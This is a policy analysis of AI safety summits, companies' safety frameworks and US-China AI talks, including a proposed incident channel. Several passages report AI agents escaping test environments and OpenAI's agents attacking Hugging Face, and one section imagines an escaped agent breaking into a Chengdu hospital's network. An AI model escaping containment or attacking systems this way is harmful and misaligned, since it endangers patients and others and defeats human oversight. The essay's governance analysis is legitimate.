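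The second product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on advanced AI that governments at Bletchley Park asked Yoshua Bengio to lead. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first full report, which 96 specialists helped to produce.

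The promise to produce the report has a better record than any other summit promise. One person was in charge, the British government provided the staff, and each summit set a date for the next version. The promise was also much easier to keep because neither the companies nor the governments that received the report had to do anything. The report overlaps with the UN's Scientific Panel, but having both has some value because the General Assembly could let the Panel lapse after its review.

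### Would they have done it anyway?

The promises with the best records were mostly those that required the least. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states can keep most of their treaties without changing their behaviour much, because they choose which treaties to sign and may mostly sign those that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone punishing violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

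They called the size of the change the "depth" of an agreement:

depth = what the agreement requires − what the party would have done without it.

A deeper agreement usually makes it more profitable to cheat. A party that cares only about its own costs and benefits will keep a promise if

gain from breaking it ≤ expected penalty for breaking it.

Suppose that breaking a public promise would cost an AI company $50 million in lost trust, and that no law applies. The company would keep a promise to publish a safety framework if doing so cost $2 million, but it would break a promise to pause for six months if the pause cost $5 billion. An observer who checked only the first promise would see that it was kept and might wrongly conclude that the company would keep the second.

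The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks required at least some signatories to go beyond what they were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so it required nothing new of them. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven had published one by December 2025. That rate, 54 per cent, is a better measure of what the promise might have changed than the 62.5 per cent for all 16.

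The dates suggest that the promise did have some effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have published similar documents so close together unless the Paris deadline prompted them. Even the three earlier frameworks may have been influenced by a summit. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

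Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that the deadline produced documents, which take little effort to write. The promise to halt fits their argument better. It required almost nothing of companies in May 2024, when none thought its models were close to an intolerable risk. By early 2026 companies had models they considered too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and four of the leading developers had weakened the promise. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to maximise profit, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier.

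### What others can build on a published promise

The best reply to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is that a shallow promise can become deeper once it is public. The Midas Project and METR could compare the companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them. Reporters noticed that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because they could compare the new text with the earlier one. Publishing a promise therefore slightly raises the expected penalty for breaking it.

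Lawmakers can turn summit promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, so the law now requires what companies promised in Seoul, which was to explain such changes. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

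Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to define measurable risk levels, which few companies did under the Seoul commitments. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI law. Velasco and colleagues think the code built on the summits' commitments. Mistral has signed it despite ignoring the Seoul deadline, while Meta published a framework before the deadline but declined to sign the code.

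The summits deserve only part of the credit for these laws. SB 1047, the Californian bill that failed in 2024, would also have required safety plans, and its sponsor introduced it three months before the Seoul summit. The published frameworks probably made the later law easier to pass, since companies could hardly object in principle to a duty they had already accepted in public.

The law may also make companies promise less. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will want cautious wording. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules, so its legal duties may not cover everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 also has the same weakness as the Seoul text, because it lets companies choose their own thresholds.

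The most useful evidence that the promises change behaviour, rather than describe what companies would do anyway, would be a case in which a company delayed or withheld a profitable model because the model had crossed a published threshold. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, but its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and the company might have paused without any framework. Internal records showing who ordered a pause and which rule they cited would be much better evidence than the pause alone. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to see such records.

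Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would also help. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul and have no published framework, but neither does Z.ai, which did sign. All three may lack one because they are Chinese and follow their own government's rules. As more laws require frameworks, the parts that no law requires will become the better test. If companies keep demanding promises that they could legally drop, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument will look much weaker for AI than it does now.

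## Whether larger summits can still deal with the most dangerous systems

Governments have retreated at the summits too, at least in their written declarations. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The number of signatories had roughly tripled, so one explanation is that the summits became too large to deal with the systems they were created to discuss.

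### Four texts on dangerous AI

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names two ways in which frontier AI could do great harm: people might deliberately misuse it, or its makers might fail to control it. The declaration expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The United States and China both signed it, which they have not done for any later summit text on catastrophic risk.

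Six months later, in Seoul, governments produced two main texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints both in full. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short, general declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement that described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley text had. They warned that a model might help terrorists or other private groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

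Participants from more than 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Its aims are to make AI open, ethical and trustworthy, avoid market concentration, improve working life and limit AI's environmental harm. The statement praises the earlier summits' work on safety but does not mention weapons or loss of control.

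The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, most of them about spreading AI's benefits. Governments addressed danger only by writing that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important" and by recognising the value of "industry-led voluntary measures".

| Summit | Signatories | Major AI powers absent | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
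| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Catastrophic harm, with special concern about cyber and biotechnology | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing | Nothing |
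| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The Paris total is approximate because countries joined late. ThePrint, an Indian news site, counted 58 countries at first, and the events organiser Climate Action later counted 61. Neither figure includes the EU or the African Union, which also joined.

Counts for New Delhi vary more. On 21 February, India's state broadcaster reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Three days later, the reported total was 91, because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined (Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and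 the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes China, Russia, Britain, the United States and every EU member state. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris

Britain complained that the Paris statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit.

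In Paris, Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with the new American government. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though that has nothing on national security and is no clearer about global governance.

The American refusal is harder to explain because the evidence is mostly second-hand. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that many people attribute it partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in The Times that the US government had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If so, the Americans did not get all they wanted, since the final statement was partly about sustainability and cited the UN's development goals. It did leave out existential risk, but the French organisers may not have needed persuading, since speakers at the opening told delegates that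 such fears were science fiction.

Vice President JD Vance stated the American position in his speech, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

Judging only by the two governments' public complaints, a stronger passage on security might have satisfied Britain but would probably have put off the United States even more.

### Why a larger group may agree on less

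When everyone has to agree, the most reluctant state limits how strict a text can be. Suppose strictness is rated from 0 to 10, and the strictest texts that five states would accept are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2. All five can agree only on a text no stricter than 2, because the fifth state would reject anything stricter. Without that state, the other four could go up to 6. In this model, adding a member can lower the limit or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

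The smaller group is not always better, because the fifth state may be where the danger comes from. Suppose that it hosts a share, h, of the world's dangerous AI development, and that every state does what it signs. If all five sign, the average strictness across all that development is 2. If only four sign, it is 6 in their countries and zero in the fifth, which averages 6(1 − h). The agreement among four is therefore better only if

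6(1 − h) > 2, which gives h < ⅔.

If shares of computing power are a fair measure of the danger, h is about 0.75 for the United States and about 0.15 for China. A strict agreement without the United States would then score only 1.5, which is worse than a weak agreement that includes it. A strict agreement without China would score 5.1.

On these numbers, the United States' refusal to sign in Paris mattered much more than China's decision not to sign in Seoul. Computing power probably understates China's share, however, because many of its AI models are open-weight. The model also overstates what these texts achieved, because none of them was binding.

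As a third option, all five states could sign the weak text and four of them could also sign the strict one. The average would then be 6(1 − h) + 2h, or 6 − 4h, which is never lower than the average under either agreement alone. This is the basic argument for running a summit in two tracks.

But the four governments may not insist on 6. If companies in the fifth state can do things that their own companies cannot, they may worry about falling behind and accept no more than 3. A narrow agreement can also be shallow even when nobody is left out. The seven G7 leaders agreed on very little about frontier AI at Évian. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries signed a declaration that did not mention weapons or loss of control, while the larger group of ministers wrote the stricter text.

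### Whether size was to blame

The summits' texts became weaker as the number of signatories grew, but 26 of the 28 countries that had accepted much stronger wording at Bletchley Park also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The newcomers had little reason to object to a sentence about terrorists and biological weapons, since nearly every country has already banned such weapons by treaty.

A change of government in Washington explains more. President Biden's government signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. President Trump had been back in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened, and his officials have opposed anything that resembles global regulation. The countries that most wanted a safety text could have written one without the United States, but that text would have left out most frontier AI companies.

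The hosts' choices also mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that in Paris companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events the participants had hastily organised themselves. The new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room, while President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. A host that wanted to discuss catastrophic risk could at least have put it on the main stage, regardless of what the Americans were willing to sign.

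A powerful speech by a company leader at the summit could not have changed either of the last two texts. EU governments had approved the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The draft in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated nine days before leaders gathered in New Delhi and matches the final text apart from small corrections. Anyone who wants stronger wording in Geneva in 2027 will need to persuade officials weeks or months ahead.

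### India's case for access and development

The Indian hosts would probably deny that their declaration was a retreat. They argued that AI's promise is best realised only when everyone shares the benefits, and that all countries need affordable access to develop and use the technology. On this view, access is a question of governance, because someone decides which countries can buy chips, which languages a model works in and who owns the data it learns from. Governments that leave those decisions to a few companies and their home countries have in effect chosen a set of rules.

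Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a similar point about data, which he said "belongs to those who generate it", according to IAPS. The hosts also wanted wide access to the summit itself. About 300,000 people attended, Brookings reports, and S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to make the event more democratic. Brookings also found that much of the world fears being shut out of AI by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit its needs.

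This is a good argument for adding access to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why the hosts dropped catastrophic risk. The ministers in Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one statement, and poorer countries would suffer from an AI-assisted epidemic at least as much as rich ones.

The declaration was also weak on India's own subject. Governments used the word "voluntary" ten times and promised poorer countries no money or computing power. They mostly "take note" of new charters, networks and playbooks, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises a critique by Marília Maciel, who found that many Indian priorities had ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. She also objected that governments had largely sidelined the UN's work on AI, which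 was about to get a forum in the Global Dialogue.

India itself did much better. IAPS reports that its government announced investment pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, but this money was for India, not the developing world in general. Although this was the first summit in the series held in the global South, only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the declaration.

The hosts can fairly reply that getting 90 countries to support any common text on AI is an achievement, especially with the United States, China and Russia among them. A later summit could build on it. But the declaration has no deadlines or measurable targets, so the next host will have little to check.

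### The Oxford plan for a more permanent series

Velasco and colleagues foresaw much of this in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. They warned that widening the agenda could draw the series into general arguments about technology, such as how to regulate social media. They argued that a clear scope helps governments reach agreements, and cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

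They proposed a separate core track, Track 1, in which leading countries and AI companies would deal only with the most advanced systems. A country could qualify through its AI abilities, experts, regulations or power over the companies that build such systems. They suggested 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Track 2, on AI in the public interest, would be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda.

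They looked at several ways of organising the rest. A fixed rotation of hosts, as in the G7, is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready. Bidding shows who is willing and able to host but favours rich countries. A permanent secretariat would keep records and check on promises, but it would need money and a home that everyone trusted. The OECD, for instance, has the staff for such work, but China is not a member. They therefore preferred a small continuing team.

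The memo's 30 authors included two people from Google DeepMind, which would gain a place in Track 1, and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit. Those connections don't make the plan wrong, but they make it unsurprising that the group valued the early summits and wanted companies to take part.

In July 2026, Velasco and a partly different group of co-authors published an update. They welcomed the summits' wider reach but found that the series still depended on informal arrangements, with agendas chosen by the host and no lasting secretariat. They asked again for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and agendas that successive hosts plan together. They also wanted separate technical meetings, so that work on frontier AI would continue however large the public event became.

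| Element | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Bids within rotating regions, with hosts chosen two years ahead | Partly adopted: hosts announced through 2028, but no formal bidding |
| Secretariat | A small team that serves several summits | Not adopted |
| Participants | A core track on advanced AI and a wider track | Not adopted |
| Agenda | A plan over several years, shared by successive hosts | Not adopted |
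| Frequency | One summit a year, with a technical meeting in between | Partly adopted: summits are roughly yearly, without the technical meetings |

Switzerland is due to host the 2027 summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The Emirates also said it would co-host the 2027 summit. Similarly, France and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before India held its own. These arrangements give the next host some experience and are the closest the series has come to the proposed "troika" of hosts.

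Governments have adopted the easiest parts of the plan. Naming a host two years ahead helps everyone prepare, and a yearly summit is less work than one every six months. A secretariat needs funding, and a shared agenda would limit each host's choice of theme. Heads of government may also be less willing to put their time and prestige into a summit whose subject someone else has chosen. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their first memo.

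### A smaller group or a narrower subject

Two tracks would solve the problem of the five states if the reluctant state could stay in the outer track, but the United States can't, because it is home to most of the frontier companies that Track 1 would be about. If the United States will accept only weak wording, a core group of 16 will end up with weak wording, just as a summit of 90 would.

Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a different solution after the Paris summit. He advised against reviving the Bletchley agenda in New Delhi, because a summit that covered everything would produce watered-down results. He wanted governments to address the security risks of the most advanced models in a separate process, with technical and security experts. He thought the United States would find this easier to accept because it would not require regulating AI across society.

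Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to raise the fifth state's limit by asking it to agree on a narrower issue. A government that accepts no more than 2 on AI regulation in general might accept 6 on keeping terrorists from using AI to attack power stations. He thought cooperation could begin there because China, Britain and the United States all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group. He suggested that countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding.

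The Seoul statement gives this idea some support. Its strongest passages, which 27 governments accepted, concern specific AI abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. The governments were much vaguer about how they would respond, and the shared thresholds they planned did not appear at the Paris summit.

A serious disadvantage of a separate process is that leaders might ignore it. Velasco and colleagues credit the presence of heads of government with getting companies to take safety more seriously. Without that attention, a technical group's recommendations could go unread by ministers, even if they were excellent. The group would probably need to report to a summit or directly to the leaders, which would bring it closer to the Oxford plan.

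By the autumn of 2026, the most prominent talks on frontier AI had moved elsewhere, to the G7, the Security Council and the meetings between Trump and Xi. Nobody designed these talks as a single process, and participants in one don't have to take up issues raised in another.

### Civil society's place at the summits

Companies have gained more from the summits than campaigners and academics have. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe a "participation paradox" in which the organisers of the later summits invited more and more civil-society groups to speak, but the groups still had almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

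Few civil-society groups attended the summit at Bletchley Park. In Paris, some sat on a steering committee and in working groups, with mixed results, but had only restricted access to the main summit. India went further by putting civil-society sessions on the official programme and approving events nearby, including one organised by Hickok and colleagues that drew more than 400 people. But civil-society groups were not allowed in on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

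All four authors work for the Global Network Initiative or for a research centre at National Law University Delhi, so they are asking for groups like their own to have more influence. They also judge influence mainly by who took part in decisions. A campaigner's argument might have reached the declaration through a sympathetic official, and nobody outside the negotiations would know. But their account fits the rest of the evidence. The New Delhi text was almost finished nine days before the leaders met, so a speaker on a panel that week had no chance to change it.

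Hickok and colleagues blame the lack of rules more than any one host. Civil-society groups learn too late who will host the next summit and what it will cover, so they struggle to raise money and prepare. There is no standard way to submit proposals, and no one has to report what happened to them. No one officially tracks whether governments have kept their promises from one summit to the next. Hickok and colleagues agree with the Oxford memo that a permanent secretariat could do much of this work.

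Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society discuss the same questions together. The Oxford plan would instead put the leading companies in the core group on advanced AI and most other outsiders in the wider track. Companies would then have even more access than their critics on the subject where their interests conflict most with the public's.

The core group may have to stay small, but a few extra seats would not make 16 members unmanageable. Even if only the companies have the models, outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project have already shown which companies published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. If executives sit in Track 1 as observers, Switzerland could offer the same status in Geneva to the groups that check their promises.

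## Whether the United States and China have agreed on anything that binds them

A separate process on the security risks of advanced AI would need the United States and China above all. Their governments have talked about AI on and off since May 2024 but have not published any text that legally binds either side. They have a statement about nuclear weapons, a promise to set up an incident channel (a line for warning each other of serious events involving AI) and an understanding about military AI that only the American side has described.

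### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in private in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint text. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

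Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers a single decision, so it is fairly clear what would contradict it. But it included no inspections and changed little for the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

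Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford University, referred more cautiously to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

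### Two accounts of the September agreement

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Export controls were the subject on which they were least likely to agree.

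China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges in the wider economic and trade talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". Two months later, China's Commerce Ministry used the same three adjectives for a meeting about farm goods, so readers can infer very little from them about what the officials achieved.

Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington that week. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

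| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If Xi did agree, his government was still using the old term within a day. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

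The disagreement over the name is fairly harmless because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. It would matter more if somebody later argued that the channel covered only systems far beyond human ability. The two accounts match closely on substance, which makes this the best-documented agreement the two countries have on AI. It is still only a promise to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident.

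Before the talks, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so Washington is unlikely to intend them to end in a treaty.

### Bessent's plan to compare tests

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Treasury's text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

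The United States and China could safely share advice on how to seal off AI test environments. Several of the year's worst incidents began when AI agents got out of such environments, so the advice would protect both countries, and it would give away little. Sharing the tests themselves would be riskier, because a good test of hacking ability may show which weaknesses a government is worried about, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

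In the same speech, Bessent was much more specific about trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that China had agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans and 10 million tonnes of coal over two years. Outsiders can check soybean shipments, but Bessent gave no number or date that would let them check the exchange of testing practices.

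### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Frudd (2026) quotes the interview at length in *Bessent*.

No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. China's account is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted by Rediff (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

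Bessent's wording leaves a lot unspecified. The first half covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only major actions. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Even an officer who confirmed each strike might have little time to judge it. If a system proposed 200 targets and the officer approved them all in half an hour, a human would be involved in every decision but would have an average of nine seconds for each.

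Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The American armed forces feel the same temptation. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

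Violations would also be very hard to detect. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump himself spoke of more than military decisions. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, and he still ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd's report does not list the guardrails. In the same week, Trump's Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

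### Could a spoken promise bind either country?

A spoken agreement could in principle bind the two countries. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but it does not rule out that spoken ones may have legal force. In 1933 an international court held Norway to something its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland 14 years earlier. In that case, however, the minister had made a note of his words, and both countries accepted that he had said them.

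Nobody has published an agreed version of what Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen. A court would also consider whether they meant to take on a legal duty, and neither government's account suggests that they did. American law requires the government to put any binding oral agreement in writing and send it to Congress. If Trump's officials do so, the understanding should be taken more seriously. For now it amounts to remarks, which carry less weight than the nuclear statement of 2024.

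### What an incident channel has to settle

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The two governments would also have to agree on at least five other things, which would be harder than setting up a telephone line.

- *Which events count.* The American proposal was for incidents that threaten national security. A threshold that high would keep trivial calls off the line, but officials might spend days arguing over whether an event had reached it.
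- *Who calls whom.* The channel came out of trade talks led by Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Neither man's staff would normally investigate a computer break-in in the middle of the night.
- *How fast.* Bessent said "promptly". An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour, so the governments would need an actual deadline, and would have to decide when the clock starts.
- *With what data.* A warning is of little use without the network addresses and accounts that the agent used. But a full explanation of how it got in might reveal a flaw that other attackers could exploit.
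- *Whether companies must report first.* A government can't pass on a warning about an incident it has not heard of.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have agreed on more in private. They have reason to keep some details secret, such as the telephone numbers, but companies would need to know which events they had to report.

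### What Washington and Moscow wrote down

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teleprinter link. They specified its route, its equipment and a backup radio circuit, and each promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

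A channel can be useful without a list of the events that qualify as emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union did not define an emergency for their hotline, but it helped in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Johnson already knew where his aircraft were, though, and an American president might not know what an AI company's agents were doing.

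In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. An equivalent rule for AI would require a government to stop the AI agent involved as well as report the incident.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with the behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been following each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, to use standard signals and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. They also agreed to exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year to discuss complaints.

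Sean Lynn-Jones judged in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreement had helped to reduce serious incidents. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed and therefore considered outside the agreement.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | US–China channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any emergency, undefined | Named manoeuvres and incidents at sea | No public definition |
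| Who communicates | Heads of government | Ships' crews, then naval attachés | Not public |
| Timing | Continuous service, prompt delivery | As a rule, 3 to 5 days' notice of planned dangers | "Promptly" |
| Regular review | None set | Every year | Dialogue sessions, no fixed interval |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | None shown |

The 1972 agreement is the better model for preventing incidents, and the hotline is the better model for explaining them. Both had an advantage over the AI channel because the governments commanded the ships and missiles themselves. Companies own most frontier AI, so an agreement between two governments would also require domestic rules.

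### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Californian company's test environment, finds a stolen password and uses it to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies patient records and slows the system that schedules operations. Nobody in the American government knows about it.

The hospital notices after six hours and tells the Chinese authorities, whose rules require fast reporting of serious cyber incidents. By hour 12 the authorities have traced the traffic to an American cloud provider. They can't tell whether this is an accident, a criminal attack or an American intelligence operation.

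The time before Washington sends a warning has three parts:

delay = time for the company to notice + time for it to tell the government + time for the government to act.

If the company takes 30 hours to notice an incident and 24 more to report it, and the government then needs another six to pass on the report, Beijing hears about it at hour 60. A better telephone line would shorten only the last six hours, because the first 54 depend on the company and on domestic law.

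American law would not help much here. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The break-in might not count if nobody in Chengdu came to harm, because the law's loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury. Trump's executive order added no duties. A channel between governments would not have shortened OpenAI's 54-day delay in warning Australia unless the company had told Washington first.

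The victim's government may well learn of the incident first, so the line should carry questions as well as warnings. Suppose Beijing could ask "Is this yours?" at hour 12, and Washington had promised to answer within a few hours. Officials could then contact the cloud provider and shut the agent down before its developer noticed anything.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Suppose its officials start with a 30 per cent suspicion that the attack is deliberate. They think Washington would send a warning after 80 per cent of real accidents, but would send a false one after only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

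(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10 per cent.

If no warning comes, it is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent.

When both sides trust a channel for warning each other about accidents, an incident without a warning looks deliberate. If Beijing expected a warning after most accidents but American companies were slow to admit them, it would mistake some accidents for attacks, and the channel could make matters worse. This is a good reason to require companies to report accidents.

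Technical records would make the warning more convincing. If the log-ins and times in the company's logs matched the hospital's records, Beijing would know that Washington had found the right agent. The logs would also include the instructions the agent had received, which are hard to forge consistently across thousands of actions, but they would not rule out that someone had sent the agent on purpose.

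In the reverse case, criminals could download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on rented computers in a third country and break into a hospital in Ohio. Bessent wants each government to warn the other of serious incidents involving "its models", but Beijing may not know what strangers do with a downloaded one. Bessent also told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. If Washington treated every such attack as an incident China should have reported, the two governments would soon be using the channel to exchange accusations. They could avoid this by basing the duty to warn on who is running the system and adding a separate duty to help investigate when a model from one country is used in an attack on the other.

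### Do talks between rivals reduce the risk?

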